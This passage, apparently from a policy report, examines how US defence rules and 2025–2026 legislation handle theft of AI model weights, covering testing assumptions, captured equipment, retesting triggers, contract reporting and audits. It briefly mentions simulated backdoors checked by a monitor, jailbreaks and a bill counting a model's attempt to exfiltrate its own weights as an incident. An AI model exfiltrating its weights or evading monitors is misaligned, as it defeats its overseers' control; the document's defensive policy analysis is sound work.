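A proof also covers only the changes that the analyst specified. A proof that covers slight changes to each pixel, for example, does not cover a tarpaulin over the vehicle. But if the weights leak, the proof remains valid as long as the model is unchanged, while an ordinary test result may need revisiting because the attacker now knows more than the testers assumed.

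A test can also assume that the attack has already succeeded. In a chapter on the US Air Force, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes testers who make a model fail through a simulated backdoor (a hidden flaw that a chosen trigger activates) and then check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

Any agency could adapt this design, even without access to its vendor's weights. To imitate a thief's crafted letter, the agency that runs the document assistant could quietly change the label on a few test letters and see whether the clerks or the other checks caught the mistake. The test would show what happens after the error, which the agency has more power to change, but not how easily a thief could cause it.

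The same chapter is less helpful about prevention. The National Academies expected the Air Force to rely on cyber defences that stop attackers from accessing its data or querying its systems, but a thief who has the weights can practise without querying the real system.

### Capture on the battlefield

The tailoring guide covers weapons and small devices that run models away from a data centre. An adversary who captures either may obtain the weights. The Department of Defense advises that the intelligence community assess whether an AI system gives US forces a technical advantage. If it does, the system's owners should protect it under policies that include anti-tamper measures, which make captured equipment harder to take apart and study.

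Anti-tamper measures may only delay a well-equipped laboratory. But a unit usually knows when it has lost a drone, whereas a theft from a server is more likely to go unnoticed. The unit can then look up which version of the model was on board. It could update the remaining drones before the adversary had time to prepare an attack, although an attack on the old version might partly work on the new one. A unit that lost drones every week would have to update its models faster than most testing procedures allow, or assume that the adversary always had a recent copy.

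### What a theft would trigger

None of the four texts explicitly requires retesting, replacing or withdrawing a model after its weights are stolen, but two contain general rules that could require this.

Under Manual 5000.101, the programme manager writes the criteria that will trigger new tests after a system enters service. The test strategy must also include a plan to monitor for design or environment changes that may call for more testing. A trigger based on design changes would miss a theft, because copying a model leaves it unchanged. The Department of Defense separately requires the strategy to list measures that need re-evaluation as the system evolves and the "threat environment" changes. A manager could reasonably count a theft as a change in the threat environment, and would do best to write this down before one occurs, when doing so doesn't require anyone to admit a loss.

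In its tailoring guide, the Department of Defense says that a system should need a new authorisation "if there is a change in risk posture". The sentence appears in a passage on adding models to systems that are already approved, and the authorising official makes the final decision. An official who learned that a foreign intelligence service had a model's weights would have good grounds to require a new authorisation. The official could also take the system out of service, since the department's organisations may operate only systems with a current authorisation, but the guide does not specify when a theft should lead officials to do this.

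The guide's controls differ on whether to keep old versions of a model. One calls for organisations to retain previous configurations so they can go back to them. Another calls for them to remove previous versions of software after an update, which would stop anyone from restoring a version that an adversary had copied. A programme could follow both by keeping a record of each old version and marking the leaked ones as unfit for use. Manual 5000.101 also calls for testers to support reverting to prior versions when a system misbehaves, so restoring a stolen model is a practical risk.

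When the department retires a system, the guide requires it to destroy the model's data, weights and test results so that they do not escape its control. This makes sense because the model's successor may share its weaknesses.

### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement an AI security policy. The policy must address threats that include model extraction, model tampering, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and it must set standards for testing and auditing. The department could choose ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy or another industry-recognised framework.

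Congress also required a report by 31 August 2026 on the department's AI security, including any gaps in its protection against threats specific to AI. The report goes to the House and Senate armed services committees, and the section does not require the department to publish it. The report could describe frankly how the department plans for stolen weights without the public seeing it.

Section 1513 is more explicit about theft. Congress included model weights in the technology to be protected and required the framework to cover the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems. Security must be proportional to the risks that theft or tampering would pose. For the systems most attractive to capable attackers, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military command.

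This gives the department a reason to work out what a theft would allow an adversary to do. A small classifier that cost little to train might get only modest protection if the department counted just the cost of training a replacement, but the strictest level if it also counted the adversary's chance to practise against a deployed weapon. The section does not specify which of these harms to count. It requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment, so a demanding test for every system is unlikely.

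A third provision could affect what the department tests. The Secretary had to establish a cross-functional team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's summary. The US Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), put the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge of the team and required an assessment of major AI systems by 2028. The framework would be a natural place to specify what an attacker knows. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that the framework may turn out less focused on safety than the law's text suggests, although it sees the Pentagon and Congress as broadly aligned on AI security.

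### Contract terms on notice of a theft

A deployer can respond to a theft only if somebody reports it. If a contractor holds the weights, its duty to report has to come from a contract or a law.

The tailoring guide includes a control called SR-8, under which an organisation and its suppliers agree in advance on how the suppliers will report supply chain compromises. The Department of Defense recommends it during development for both models and infrastructure. SR-8 is the guide's closest control to a clause on stolen weights, but the guide names it without explaining what suppliers should report. Contract drafters have to decide whether a copied model counts as a compromise when nobody has altered the original.

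Section 1513 could make such terms more uniform. It requires the department to amend its procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors must follow the new framework. The framework must cover incident reporting procedures, which could easily include a duty to report theft of the weights. However, Congress did not specify how soon a contractor must report or what the department must then do.

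Some legislators want more specific rules. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The first item on the bill's list of covered incidents is the theft, unauthorised acquisition or exfiltration of model weights. The definition also includes credible evidence of attempts and cases in which a model tries to exfiltrate its own weights. Under the bill, copying the weights without authorisation would be enough to count as an incident, a question that SR-8 leaves open.

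The bill would also require tests of high-consequence systems, such as those that support lethal targeting, under "adversarial conditions where feasible". Before approving such a system, a senior official would have to ensure that it had fallback procedures in case of compromise. If "compromise" included theft of the weights, the department would have to decide in advance how to carry on without the model. The bill's testing requirement, like the other texts here, does not specify what the adversary knows.

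The House Armed Services Committee also prepared provisions for the fiscal 2027 act that include a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department.

### Where the test results go

These texts show what the department requires and recommends, but a requirement is weak evidence of what testers do, because a programme may exceed it or obtain a waiver. The evidence of actual testing is mainly in the files.

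According to the tailoring guide, the security authorisation package for a system that uses a model includes the model's test results, where the model came from and how its developers trained it. The authorising official reads the package before deciding whether to accept the risk. These packages are not normally public because they describe weaknesses in working systems. Manual 5000.101 also covers special access programmes, whose existence may be secret. A lack of public documents describing tests with stolen weights would therefore not show whether the department has run any.

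Organisations within the Department of Defense can reuse one another's packages to avoid repeating tests, a practice called reciprocity. The department tells them to check that the evidence meets the security objectives of the new use. This check depends on what the first testers wrote down. Suppose one office tests a model against attackers who can only send queries, finds it acceptable for sorting supply requests, and records that it "passed adversarial testing". A second office that wants to use the model for intelligence reports cannot tell from this phrase whether the testers had the weights.

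Tests of a vendor's model should also be distinguished from tests of a government's deployment. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both evaluate companies' models. If an evaluator with white-box access jailbreaks a model, the deployed system may still have filters that block the same prompt, or tools that make a successful jailbreak much more harmful. Good results have similar limits, since a model that refuses dangerous requests may still missort a letter written to mislead it.

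Manual 5000.101 accounts for this difference. Its tests focus on the model "as integrated" with the rest of the system, and they must evaluate how the model interacts with other components and with users. Such tests are more relevant to stolen weights, provided that the attackers in them have the exact version in service.

An inspector general or other auditor with the right clearance could settle much of the uncertainty without publishing any weaknesses. For each deployed model, the auditor could check whether any test team had attacked the whole system using the weights, which version the team had used, and whether the programme's written triggers for retesting included a theft. If the auditor published only the number of systems that met each condition, the public would learn far more about practice than it can from the manuals.
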